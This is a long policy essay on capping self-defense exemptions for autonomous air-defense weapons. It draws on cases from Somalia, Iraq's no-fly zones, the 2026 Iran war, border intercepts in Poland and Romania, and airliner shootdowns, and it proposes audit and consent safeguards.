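President Biden tightened the rules again in January 2021 and required White House permission for most strikes outside war zones. The White House then turned down a handful of Africa Command's requests, according to a New York Times report that RallyPoint reposted. On July 20, the command anyway struck al-Shabaab fighters who were attacking the Danab, a Somali commando unit, near Galkayo. U.S. Africa Command (2021) said it acted under "collective self-defense authority". Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that no American troops were with the Danab because their advisers were working remotely. The Pentagon's spokesman said the command's head, General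 Stephen Townsend, hadn't needed to ask permission.

Representative Ilhan Omar (2021) wrote to Biden to ask what exempted this strike from his restrictions and how it differed from the strikes that the White House had refused. The administration's 2022 policy required the president's approval for new targets but kept the self-defense exception. By then, officials had described almost all Biden-era strikes in Somalia as collective self-defense, according to Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means for the War*, which adds that some looked more like air support for Somali offensives.

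Evasion probably isn't the whole explanation. Somalia's government cooperated with the strikes, and the Danab were under fire in July 2021. *Still at War* counts 49 strikes in 2020, about a dozen in July and August 2021, and then none until the following February. So the restriction had an effect, even though most of the remaining strikes were justified under the exception.

U.S. Africa Command also kept using the self-defense label after President Trump loosened the rules in 2025. By the end of May, it had doubled the previous year's total of strikes, but its *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting al Shabaab* (2025) still called an April attack a "collective self-defense airstrike". Some of this is habit. A senior military lawyer told Gaston that "the exception has swallowed the rule for so long" that it had become the status quo.

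### Operation Southern Focus

After the 1991 Gulf War, American and British aircraft patrolled two no-fly zones over Iraq. Their crews could fire when Iraqi forces shot at or threatened them, and for years they mostly hit the gun or missile battery responsible. In 1999, President Clinton expanded the permitted targets to include other parts of Iraq's air defenses.

In the summer of 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld further expanded the response to Iraqi fire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Before the War* (2004). Guns and mobile radars could move before aircraft hit them, so crews began to respond by bombing command posts and communications links. In this campaign, called Operation Southern Focus, aircrews dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets from June 2002 until the invasion in March 2003.

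The official label was still self-defense. In September 2002, aircraft bombed a command center at an airfield 240 miles west of Baghdad, and the U.S. Air Force's *Coalition forces strike Iraqi air defense site* (2002) described such strikes as "a self-defense measure". According to the U.S. Air Force, crews also bombed artillery because it endangered ground troops in Kuwait, a purpose that goes well beyond protecting patrol aircraft.

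General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said afterward that his crews wouldn't have had to hit any of these targets if Iraq had stopped shooting at or threatening their aircraft. He had a point, since Iraq fired on the patrols nearly 500 times in 2002 and Saddam Hussein had offered a bounty to any unit that shot one down. But General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that by March 2003 Iraq's air defenses were "pretty much out of business". When Moseley disclosed the plan in July 2003, Democracy Now!'s *U.S.: Iraq War Preparations Began in 2002 With Air Strikes* (2003) contrasted it with the earlier public claim that pilots were only enforcing the no-fly zones.

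Responses per Iraqi attack rose in late 2002, but an auditor who took each strike separately and asked whether Iraq had fired first might have approved nearly all of them. Rumsfeld estimated that Iraqi attacks had outnumbered responses by about ten to one over the years. In the first nine months of 2002 there were 406 attacks and about 60 responses, or one response for every seven attacks. Subtracting those from the full-year totals leaves roughly 90 attacks and 30 responses in the last three months, or one response for every three attacks. These figures are rounded, but more Iraqi fire can't explain the rise in responses per attack.

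### The February 2026 attack on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and both governments invoked self-defense. Israel's defense minister called the attack "preemptive" (Mazumdaru, 2026, *Israel says launched 'preemptive' strike against Iran*).

American officials gave different reasons as the weeks went by:

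- On March 2, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States had known that Israel would strike and that Iran would retaliate against American forces. Iranian field commanders had orders to respond automatically, he said in AFP's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026).
- On March 10, the US ambassador told the Security Council that any judgment of imminence had to account for decades of Iranian conduct. His letter listed acts going back to 1979.
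- On April 21, the State Department's legal adviser described the attack as the latest round of an armed conflict already under way. He did not rely on an imminent threat, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

A former official who helped draft earlier letters of this kind rejected the March version in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). He argued that no Iranian armed attack had preceded the war, that talks were due to continue the following week, and that any right to respond to the 1979 hostage crisis had expired long ago. More than 100 international law experts in the United States also called the attack a clear violation of the Charter. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen instead suggested that the mild reaction of some Western governments reflected dissatisfaction with the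 law itself, and that the law should change. The dispute was still going on in November, when Iran's foreign minister argued that future risks alone don't justify self-defense, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

Rubio's argument is the most troubling for a cap. He reasoned that an ally's planned attack made retaliation likely, and he counted the expected retaliation as the imminent threat. If a cap exempted responses to "imminent threats", a government could qualify for the exemption by preparing its own offensive. Rubio also cited Iran's standing orders for automatic retaliation as a reason to strike first. Weapons that automatically shoot down missiles, and do nothing else, don't give an enemy that reason.

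### Four ways to stretch an exemption

A self-defense exemption can expand to protect more parties. In Somalia, the US military went from defending its own troops to defending African Union troops, and then a Somali unit with no Americans present. In Syria, it shot down an Iranian drone and a Syrian jet in June 2017 to protect local militias. Protected parties may also seek broader protection. Somalia's president asked Washington to loosen its definition of collective self-defense, according to FCNL (2022). The Pentagon's directive already covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles, which a commander can send into danger without risking a crew. To limit such expansion, drafters can list the protected sites, ships and partners by name and require a senior official to approve additions.

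Self-defense exemptions can also be stretched to cover distant future threats or events long past. Gaston reports that the wording in the American rules of engagement that lets a less immediate threat count as "imminent" dates only from 2005. A German commander in Afghanistan told her that his American colleagues saw hostile intent in a bomb maker who was several days' drive from any international troops. The letter on Iran reached back 47 years. A rule that exempts only fire at a weapon already on its way avoids both problems.

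Commanders can change where an attack happens by moving their forces forward to draw fire. Rumsfeld first pulled the patrols over Iraq out of the riskiest areas because hitting mobile guns wasn't worth the danger to pilots, then sent them back once an Iraqi shot would let them bomb something valuable. The scholar Ken Menkhaus warned that more ground support in Somalia would more often put American advisers where al-Shabaab was about to attack, according to News Sniffer's copy of the New York Times story *In Somalia, U.S. Escalates a Shadow War*. Neither example proves that anyone wanted an attack, but some American troops in Afghanistan reportedly did use "baited self-defense" to draw insurgents out. A cap can't forbid ships to sail near an enemy, but it can make baiting useless by limiting a ship's automatic response to shooting down the incoming missile.

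The exemption's limit on targets matters most. Southern Focus depended on shifting targets from the gun that fired to the cable that connected its radar to headquarters. If the exemption covers only incoming weapons, stretching its other limits mainly leads to more interceptions rather than more bombing.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most useful safeguard is to define exempt targets by behavior that sensors can observe. A rule limited to uncrewed weapons flying toward a protected area would not have exempted the strikes in Somalia, Southern Focus or the opening attack on Iran. It might have exempted the shooting down of the armed Iranian drone in Syria, which was approaching an American outpost. Judgments about intent are much less reliable. In February 2010, an American drone crew in Afghanistan inferred hostile intent from a convoy's movements and intercepted radio chatter, but the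 vehicles held only civilians.

However, a rule based on observable facts can miss real threats. An explosive boat isn't "in flight", so if the drafters forgot about boats, a ship's automatic guns would stay under the cap when one approached. An enemy who knows the definition can also design weapons to fall outside it. Someone therefore has to update the definition, and each update is another chance to stretch it. Software increases this risk because one changed setting could apply to every battery in a fleet overnight.

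For every exempt shot, the weapon should automatically save its sensor data, the target's predicted path, the software settings and the reason the shot qualified. The reason should be recorded at the time because officials' explanations change. The Pentagon cited the UN Charter for the July 2021 strike in Somalia, according to Task & Purpose. Five weeks later, U.S. Africa Command (2021) cited the 2001 law on al-Qaeda for another strike that was also labeled self-defense. Automatic recording wouldn't slow down the crew, but an enemy who stole the records could learn exactly how well the radar works. The records therefore need strong protection, and a copy should be kept elsewhere in case the ship sinks.

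Records achieve little unless somebody can act on them. The UN Charter requires states to report self-defense to the Security Council immediately. The United States sent its letter on Iran ten days into the war. Just Security accepts that this met the procedural requirement, but the letter didn't restrain anything.

A reviewer from outside the firing unit should therefore have the power to suspend an exemption after the fact, since review before each shot would defeat the exemption's purpose. How independent the reviewer must be depends on who might abuse the rule. An inspector from another brigade might catch a careless battery commander, but Rumsfeld himself ordered the change in Iraq, so only someone outside the Pentagon, such as a legislative committee with security clearances, could have challenged it. Outsiders take time to train and may misread a confusing raid. Commanders who expect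 unfair reviews may also hesitate to use the exemption when they need it, and people could die as a result.

Automatic expiry works best for additions to the exemption, such as a newly protected partner or a larger defended area. These could lapse after 30 days unless a senior official renews them. A ship's basic permission to shoot down incoming missiles shouldn't lapse, since an enemy could attack on day 31. Even an addition should never expire in the middle of a raid. Officials can easily argue their way around a deadline that exists only on paper, but software can enforce the date without waiting for lawyers to agree. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, gives presidents 60 days to end hostilities that Congress hasn't authorized. Just Security notes that if the conflict with Iran had continued since June 2025, as the State Department claimed, that period would have run out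 long ago.

### Warning signs for an auditor

None of these signs proves abuse, and most have an innocent explanation that an auditor can check.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rising share of exempt shots far from the defended site | Defense may have become hunting | New interceptors reach farther |
| Exempt engagements rising faster than incoming weapons | Responses per attack rose during Southern Focus | More weapons are heading for protected sites |
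| A jump in exempt shots after another restriction tightens | Self-defense strikes dominated in Somalia after 2021 | The enemy attacked more often |
| A long delay between an attack and the exempt shot | Crews over Iraq sometimes answered days later | The clocks in the records disagree |
| Stationary targets | Incoming weapons move | The radar followed a false track |
| A growing list of protected units or places | Each addition brings more possible targets under the exemption | The enemy's weapons gained range |
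| Identical explanations for different events | Nobody may have examined the individual case | One raid produced many similar shots |

Africa Command's April 2025 press releases about two strikes are a mild example of the last sign. The command wrote that al-Shabaab had "proved both its will and capability" to attack American forces, and used the same phrase about the Somali branch of the Islamic State. That may be true of both groups, but it doesn't explain why either strike was necessary on the day it was carried out.

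Suppose a battery makes 200 exempt shots in the spring, 10 of them at targets more than 40 kilometers from its base. In the fall it again makes 200, but 60 are at targets beyond that distance, so the share has risen from 5 percent to 30. The auditor should ask whether the battery received longer-range interceptors. If it didn't, the auditor should replay the radar tracks of those 60 targets to see how many were heading for the base. Auditors need the raw tracks because a unit that knows the warning signs can keep them out of its summaries.

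### The inherent-right objection

Military lawyers may object to these restrictions on principle, because Article 51 of the UN Charter calls self-defense an "inherent right". In their view, a policy can't limit defensive shots any more than it can order a soldier to stand still under fire.

But armed forces already regulate the right of individual self-defense. According to Gaston, the American rules of engagement let troops defend themselves "unless otherwise directed by a unit commander". Corn (2021) argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that service members use force as agents of the state, so the state's legal obligations apply to them even when they defend themselves. A right of self-defense is even harder to justify for a weapon, which has no life to protect.

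A cap limits only what machines may do unaided, so commanders can still order any lawful shot. But a raid may leave no time to give the order, so the exemption has to cover interception generously. For strikes on distant launchers, requiring an officer's decision takes little away from self-defense.

Commanders will still face unforeseen emergencies, so the cap should include an override that an officer can explicitly invoke for a fixed number of hours. Some officers would overuse it, but the records would show each use as an override, whereas stretching the definition of self-defense looks like ordinary compliance. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep the definition narrow. Hathaway (2023) warns that each new American claim of self-defense gives other states an argument they can use, and a rival could program its autonomous weapons to follow the same interpretation.

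## Setting rules for intercepts near borders and over third countries

Interceptors and the wreckage of what they hit can cross borders. A defensive shot can therefore pull another country into a war, even if the exemption that permits it covers only incoming weapons. The interceptor may miss and kill someone in a neighboring country, or the attacker may decide that a country hosting the defense has joined the other side.

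### Two deaths in Przewodów

On November 15, 2022, during a large Russian raid on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain drying facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometers from the Ukrainian border. It killed two workers. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack there could have brought the whole alliance into the war. President Zelensky at first blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, according to the BBC (2022).

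The next day, NATO said that a Ukrainian air defense missile had probably caused the explosion and that nothing indicated a deliberate attack. Poland's president called that explanation "highly probable", according to DW's *Ukraine updates*.

A formal finding took ten more months, until September 2023, when Poland's justice minister said that prosecutors had an "unequivocal opinion" that the missile was Ukrainian (The Moscow Times, 2023). According to the investigators' reconstruction in The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*, Ukraine fired two S-300 missiles at the incoming raid. One hit its target, while the other flew on into Poland, and its self-destruct mechanism failed. Kyiv denied this. Prosecutors later suspended the case because Ukraine wasn't cooperating, according to Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket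 in Pshevodovo was suspended*.

A preliminary answer within a day was fast enough because no NATO member had fired back. Software authorized to strike a missile's launch site would have had to decide within minutes, and the launch site was apparently a friendly battery defending its own country.

Radar operators can also mistake a stray interceptor for an attack. In July 2026, shortly before a NATO summit in Ankara, alliance radars detected a fast missile heading toward Turkish airspace from the direction of Georgia, and operators first took it for a ballistic missile. BlackSeaNews, citing *Der Spiegel*, says that Turkey sounded air raid alarms and a German Patriot battery went to its highest readiness. The missile, which fell into the Black Sea, turned out to be a Russian air defense missile that had gone off course after its launch from Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia.

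An exemption limited to interception handles this kind of mistake fairly well. If the missile had been heading for a city, shooting it down would have been right no matter who fired it or why. The danger lies in what a government does next if it believes it was attacked. A cap agreement could reduce that danger by requiring each side to send its neighbors the launch time, position and track of any interceptor that may have crossed the border. Under such a rule, Ukraine and Poland might have settled the main facts within an hour.

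### Poland and Romania start shooting

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Some may have strayed, because jamming can push drones off course. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down a few of them. It was the first time since the 2022 invasion that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Poland asked for formal consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to the region. Russia did not retaliate, and nobody died. The best-known damage was to the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki, and a Polish minister later said a missile from a Polish jet had probably hit it.

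Later that month, Poland was planning a law to let its forces shoot down Russian drones over Ukraine without NATO or EU approval, according to the Ukrainian site NewsOboz. Firing earlier would keep the debris out of Poland. But Polish forces would be firing in Ukrainian airspace, which Russia could much more easily describe as joining the war.

Poland changed its rules for firing on objects in its own airspace on October 1, 2026. Previously, a pilot had to fly close enough to see what an object was. According to Notes from Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026), "positive identification" is now enough, based on the object's speed, altitude, course and flight behavior, together with the absence of a friend-or-foe signal. The deputy defense minister said that jet drones and cruise missiles leave very little time to react. The pilot or the operational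 commander makes the decision and may use information from Ukraine, according to h.ua's *Польща спростила збиття повітряних об'єктів з 1 жовтня* (2026).

The new Polish rule doesn't authorize autonomous fire, but it removes one of the practical obstacles to automating the decision, though Poland probably didn't intend this. A computer can check every item on the rule's list, whereas it could never have replaced the pilot's visual check from the cockpit.

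In 2025 Romania passed a law allowing it to shoot down drones, but it didn't use the law until July 24, 2026, when an F-16 destroyed a drone over what the president called an uninhabited area, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Romania Shoots Down Drone in Its Airspace for First Time, Says President* (2026). Romanian pilots shot down three drones in three days. ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026) reports that at least 19 drones had entered Romanian airspace that year, and that one injured a mother and child in May when it crashed into an apartment block. Radu Tudor, a Romanian analyst, thought NATO had held fire until July because it feared escalation.

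After the shootdowns, Romania expelled a member of the Russian mission. Russia's embassy denied sending combat drones to Romania and promised to respond to the expulsion, but it did not threaten to respond to the shootdowns. This is only one case, but it suggests that a state can destroy an uncrewed weapon over its own territory with a fairly low risk of retaliation.

Romanian pilots had already shot down another drone over Estonia in May, and that one was Ukrainian. An exemption for only "enemy" drones would not have covered it. A stray friendly drone with a warhead is just as dangerous to the people below, so the exemption should depend on where a weapon is going rather than who sent it.

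### Jordan and the Gulf states

Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, and Jordan's air defenses shot down some that entered its airspace. Fragments fell in several places without causing significant damage. Jordan's government said the objects had "posed a threat to our people and populated areas". Iran's Fars news agency had reported that Iran would strike Jordan if it hindered the attack, according to TASS's *Jordan intercepts drones violating its airspace*.

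Iran didn't carry out that threat in 2024. Jordan summoned Iran's ambassador, and Foreign Minister Ayman Safadi said Jordan sought no conflict with Iran, according to The Media Line's *Jordan Intercepts Iranian Drones, Summons Tehran’s Ambassador for Talks*. The interceptions also angered some Jordanians. A student who lived near fallen wreckage told DW she rejected her country's "involuntary involvement in this war".

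In 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Jordan. Petra, the Jordanian state news agency, reported in *Army intercepts 2 Iranian missiles, 2 drones targeting Jordanian territory* (2026) that Jordan's air force shot down two missiles and two drones in 24 hours, while police answered 18 reports of falling debris and projectiles. On another day, a drone and a missile got through and injured two people, according to The Jordan Times' *JAF says Iran targets Jordan with 3 drones, missile, leaving two injured*.

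Interception probably wasn't the main reason for these attacks, because Jordan also hosts American forces. An analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post thinks Jordan avoided repercussions in the region by presenting its interceptions as a defense of its sovereignty, and points out that Iran's embassy in Amman stayed open.

The law mostly supports Jordan's position. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state that uses force to resist violations of its neutrality does not commit a hostile act. But Kudrin (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran War*, doubts that a country with large American bases can separate its own defense from the American war effort. If Qatar shoots down a missile, it may save US refueling aircraft supporting strikes on Iran. Shortly before the war, the US military also set up a cell at Al Udeid to coordinate regional air and missile defense.

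Kudrin borrows a possible test from the rules on when a state is responsible for helping another break the law. The helper is responsible only if it actually knows the circumstances and makes a meaningful contribution. By that test, a Gulf state that shoots down a missile over its capital has a strong legal position, even if an American base happens to benefit, but a state that feeds its radar tracks to American strike planners does not. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) draws a similar line, arguing that Iran had no legal basis to attack Gulf states that neither committed aggression nor let others use their territory for offensive operations.

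Britain moved beyond interception almost at once. On March 1, 2026, the UK Government (2026) said that its aircraft were intercepting drones and missiles at the request of regional allies, and that this did not signal any wider involvement in the war. In the same statement, it accepted an American request to help with "specific and limited defensive action against missile facilities in Iran". The prime minister told Parliament the next day that shooting down every missile was impossible, so the only way to prevent the attacks was to destroy missiles at their depots or launchers (UK Government, 2026). Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) objects that this reasoning mixes lawful self-defense with an unlawful war.

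Interception alone would let some missiles through, as the prime minister said. But an attacker deciding whom to treat as an enemy sees a British jet shooting down a drone over Jordan very differently from a British runway used to bomb Iran. A host that wants to stay out of a war should therefore permit interception and launcher strikes in separate documents, so that agreeing to the first doesn't commit it to the second.

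Debris can cause harm in the host country even if the attacker accepts the host country's neutrality. Kudrin mentions civilians injured in Bahrain in connection with a drone strike and an attempt to intercept it. Falling debris also killed people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, according to The Law Reporters' *From Missile Spillover to International Courts*. NATO forces shot down four Iranian missiles in Turkey in March 2026, and wreckage from the second landed in empty fields, according to Defense News' *NATO defenses shoot down ballistic missile in Turkey* (2026). Turkey protested and issued warnings but did not join the war.

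### Does interception calm a crisis?

Turkey's restraint fits the best argument for a generous exemption, which is that governments retaliate mainly when an attack kills their people. American behavior fits it too. In January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, and within a week American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In June 2025, Patriots stopped 13 of the 14 missiles that Iran fired at Al Udeid. Nobody died, the United States didn't hit back, and President Trump announced a ceasefire within hours. (Iran had also warned that the attack was coming, so the interceptors don't deserve all the credit.)

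Israel's response to Iran's attack in April 2024 is the most cited case. Israel and its partners stopped about 99 percent of the drones and missiles. The attack badly wounded a young girl but killed nobody in Israel. On April 19, Israel answered with a small strike that damaged an air defense radar near Isfahan. Iran played down the strike, and the exchange ended.

Other factors may explain Israel's restraint. President Biden urged Prime Minister Netanyahu to "take the win" and refused to join a counterattack. Israel was fighting in Gaza and still needed the countries that had just helped defend it. Iran had signaled the attack in advance and declared the matter closed afterward. These explanations don't rule out interception as a cause, since Biden could hardly have told Netanyahu to take the win if a hundred Israelis had died.

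Iran attacked again in October 2024, and 32 missiles got through to Nevatim air base. Israel's response that month was much larger and hit air defenses and missile factories. More missiles got through and the retaliation was bigger, as the argument predicts. But the October attack also killed almost nobody (a piece of a missile killed one man, a Palestinian in the West Bank), so deaths can't explain the difference. It was Iran's second attack in six months, and by then Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally Iran had counted on to deter Israel.

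Good defenses could also make a government bolder, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Israel had some of the best missile defenses in the world when it attacked Iran in June 2025. The evidence seems reasonably good that interception lowers the pressure to retaliate in the days after an attack, but poor on whether it prevents wars over the longer run. The short-run effect is enough to matter for a cap, because a tight cap that lets through missiles that kill people may cause the escalation it was meant to prevent.

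### How much warning each border rule gives up

A country that wants these benefits without a second Przewodów has to decide where its weapons may fire by themselves. Each restriction closes some strip of airspace to autonomous fire, and the cost in time is simple to calculate:

warning given up = width of the closed strip ÷ speed of the incoming weapon

Suppose a base lies 20 kilometers from a border and its radar detects incoming weapons 40 kilometers away, so half of that distance is over the neighbor's territory. A drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour would arrive 16 minutes after detection. A jet drone at an assumed 450 kilometers an hour would arrive in 5 minutes 20 seconds, and a missile at 300 meters a second in 133 seconds. The table shows how much of that time each rule prohibits autonomous fire.

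| Rule | Closed strip | Drone | Jet drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor consents in advance | None | None | None | None |
| No autonomous fire across the border | 20 km | 8 min | 2 min 40 s | 67 s |
| The same, plus a 10 km buffer at home where a human must approve | 30 km | 12 min | 4 min | 100 s |
| Autonomous fire only by guns at the base that reach 5 km | 35 km | 14 min | 4 min 40 s | 117 s |

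The buffer only slightly weakens the defense against ordinary drones. A drone takes four minutes to cross those 10 kilometers, so an officer who needs ten seconds per approval can approve 24 shots. A missile crosses them in 33 seconds, which is enough time for three approvals. The automatic system then has only another 33 seconds, including the interceptor's flight time.

A buffer measured in time would work better than one measured in kilometers. The rule could require human approval until an incoming weapon is two minutes from the protected site. Autonomous fire would begin 5 kilometers out for the ordinary drone, 15 for the jet drone and 36 for the missile. For both drones, autonomous fire would stay on the home side of the border. Only the missile would require it over the neighboring country, so the two governments could limit their agreement to missiles.

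The last row of the table gives one way to keep debris inside the defending country. Interceptors that miss are a bigger problem than the drone's own wreckage. If a gun hits a drone flying level at 150 kilometers an hour and an altitude of two kilometers, the pieces fall for about 20 seconds and travel less than a kilometer forward, away from the border. An interceptor that misses keeps flying toward the border. The S-300s in the Przewodów case had a range of 75 to 90 kilometers, so a battery firing toward the border would have to be 90 kilometers back from it to be sure that every miss landed inside the country.

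Few countries can leave a strip that wide undefended. They can instead position long-range launchers to fire along the border or inland, and use short-range guns near the border. Moving the guns in this example to within 5 kilometers of the border would let them open fire as soon as a drone crossed, about eight minutes before it reached the base instead of two. Self-destruct mechanisms also help, but Przewodów is a reason not to rely on them alone. Intercepts over a country's own territory should happen over fields or water where possible, since such intercepts killed people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

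A ban on firing across borders may be unworkable for defense against long-range ballistic missiles. A missile fired from Iran at Israel crosses other countries, and the interceptors that work at the highest altitudes may have to hit it over one of them. Prior consent is the only option in the table that allows those intercepts.

The country under the flight path must consent to the interception. A defender acting on behalf of another country also needs a request from that country, a condition the International Court of Justice set for collective self-defense. Lieber Institute's *Dilemmas of Defense* (2025) applies this to the American interceptions for Israel in 2024 and finds the self-defense case plausible, partly because the United States only shot down projectiles and took no further action against Iran. But it concludes that a country that intervenes directly cannot be neutral.

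General defense agreements are a poor substitute for specific consent to autonomous intercepts. A 2021 agreement lets American forces and aircraft move freely around Jordan, according to DW's *Are Jordan and Saudi Arabia defending Israel?*, but that doesn't settle whether a computer may fire an interceptor over Amman. A usable agreement would list the permitted weapons and altitudes, specify who pays for damage, and let the host withdraw its consent. Any withdrawal should immediately update the weapon's settings, or the battery may keep firing without the host's consent.

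A base can gain more time from shared tracking than it loses to the restrictions. If a neighbor's radars pick up an ordinary drone 100 kilometers before the base's own radar does, the base gains 40 minutes, five times what it loses by not firing across the border. A country that worries about becoming a party to the war could receive such tracks without sending any. That would be somewhat unfair to the neighbor, but by Kudrin's test it would be much easier to defend than supplying data for somebody else's strikes.

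## Protecting airliners and friendly aircraft

An exemption for fire at uncrewed weapons is safe only if the defense can tell those weapons from aircraft with people aboard. Air defenders have often failed to make this distinction, and their mistakes have killed hundreds of airline passengers. Friendly pilots are at risk too. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports, citing congressional figures, that friendly forces shot down three of the four F-15E fighters the United States lost in its campaign against Iran.

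### How defenders identify an aircraft

Airliners carry transponders, radio devices that answer a radar's signal with a code and the plane's altitude. Many also broadcast their GPS position. Military aircraft have an encrypted system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A battery or fighter sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft with the current codes answers automatically.

A correct answer to an encrypted challenge is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is weak evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft's equipment may be broken or switched off, its codes may be out of date, an enemy may be jamming the signal, or the equipment that sent the challenge may be faulty. Airliners can't answer the encrypted challenge. Defenders also jam GPS to throw drones off course, which can make an airliner's broadcast position wrong or missing. Meduza's *Kazakhstan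 releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025) notes that the investigators urged airlines to assess the risk of flying where GPS signals drop out.

A defender can use flight plans to know which aircraft to expect, where and when. But planes leave late, and a battery may have no working connection to air traffic control. Radar measures speed, altitude and course without the aircraft's cooperation, but operators under stress can misread them.

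A fighter pilot can also identify an aircraft by sight. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot said that pilots normally send the coded challenge, look at the aircraft if it doesn't answer, and fire only if it also shows hostile intent. Checking this way takes minutes, requires a fighter in the right place, and can fail even in daylight. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and shot both down, killing 26 people.

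### Four airliners

| Flight | Alert state | Mistake | Time to decide | Deaths | Fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 3, 1988 | US cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats | Climbing airliner taken for an attacking fighter | About 3 min 40 s | 290 | Human |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, Oct. 4, 2001 | Ukrainian military exercise | Missile homed on the airliner instead of a target drone | None, since nobody meant to fire at it | 78 | Human and machine |
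| Ukraine International 752, Jan. 8, 2020 | Iran expecting an American strike | Departing airliner taken for an incoming threat | About 45 s | 176 | Human |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, Dec. 25, 2024 | Ukrainian drones over Russia | Not established | Not published | 38 | Disputed |

When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, its new Aegis computer system had more accurate information than the crew acted on. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*, a post on a Norwegian air defense blog, explains that the system picked up the airliner's civilian signal and a military signal, almost certainly from an Iranian F-14 parked at the same airport. The crew attributed the military signal to the airliner. Aegis also showed that the plane was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending toward the ship. The US Navy's investigators blamed stress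 and human error and found that the equipment had worked. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, correctly judged that the plane was an airliner but said nothing because he assumed that *Vincennes* knew more.

Whether a computer would have shot down the airliner depends on its programming. It would have fired if its software relied on the military signal, but not if the software checked whether the target was descending.

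Siberia Airlines 1812 was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk when a missile exploded near it over the Black Sea. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates crashes in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that Ukrainian forces had fired the missile, an S-200, at a target drone off Crimea. The missile flew on and homed in on the airliner, more than 200 kilometers from the launcher. Human approval to fire did not protect the airliner, because the launch crew had approved a shot at the drone.

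Iran shot down Ukraine International Flight 752 a few hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq. According to Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, a mobile battery's crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the airliner appeared on their screen more than 100 degrees from its true direction. The operator reported the target, but the message never reached the coordination center. He fired without the approval his orders required, and again half a minute later. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but also blamed more senior Iranian officials, who had left the airspace open.

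The fourth case is still unclear. Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 was about to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, when something struck it twice in quick succession, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). The crew flew on across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that night and that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the plane, perhaps because they self-destructed.

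Kazakhstan's interim report on the Azerbaijan Airlines crash says that parts of a warhead presumably caused the damage to the plane but that investigators couldn't establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. In 2026 the final report was still due "in the coming months", according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*. It does not seem to have appeared since.

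Russia and Azerbaijan agreed on the phrase "unintended operation of an air defense system" in the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That could mean a software fault, a missile that missed a drone, or an officer's mistake. A leaked note suggests an officer's mistake. In it, a Russian captain reportedly took responsibility for passing on the final order to fire, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025). The Azerbaijani outlet that published the note also blamed poor communications equipment, according to MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025). Nobody has publicly authenticated the note.

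### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot system misclassified the aircraft in both of its fatal shootdowns of 2003, which are often cited as machine errors. But the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew launched the missile themselves, after about a minute to decide. The jet hadn't answered the IFF challenge, probably because of a fault. Norsk Luftvern writes that the battery "engaged autonomously", which is easily misread as meaning that it fired without a human decision. The inquiry used "autonomous" to describe a battery cut off from the wider network, and this one was still waiting for its communications equipment.

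The loss of the US Navy F-18 eleven days later shows that two matching classifications can both be wrong. According to Norsk Luftvern, two Patriot batteries separately classified the jet as a ballistic missile, and the match made the command center more confident. Two radars of the same type that suffer the same interference are poor checks on each other, so a drafter who requires confirmation from a second sensor should require a different kind of sensor.

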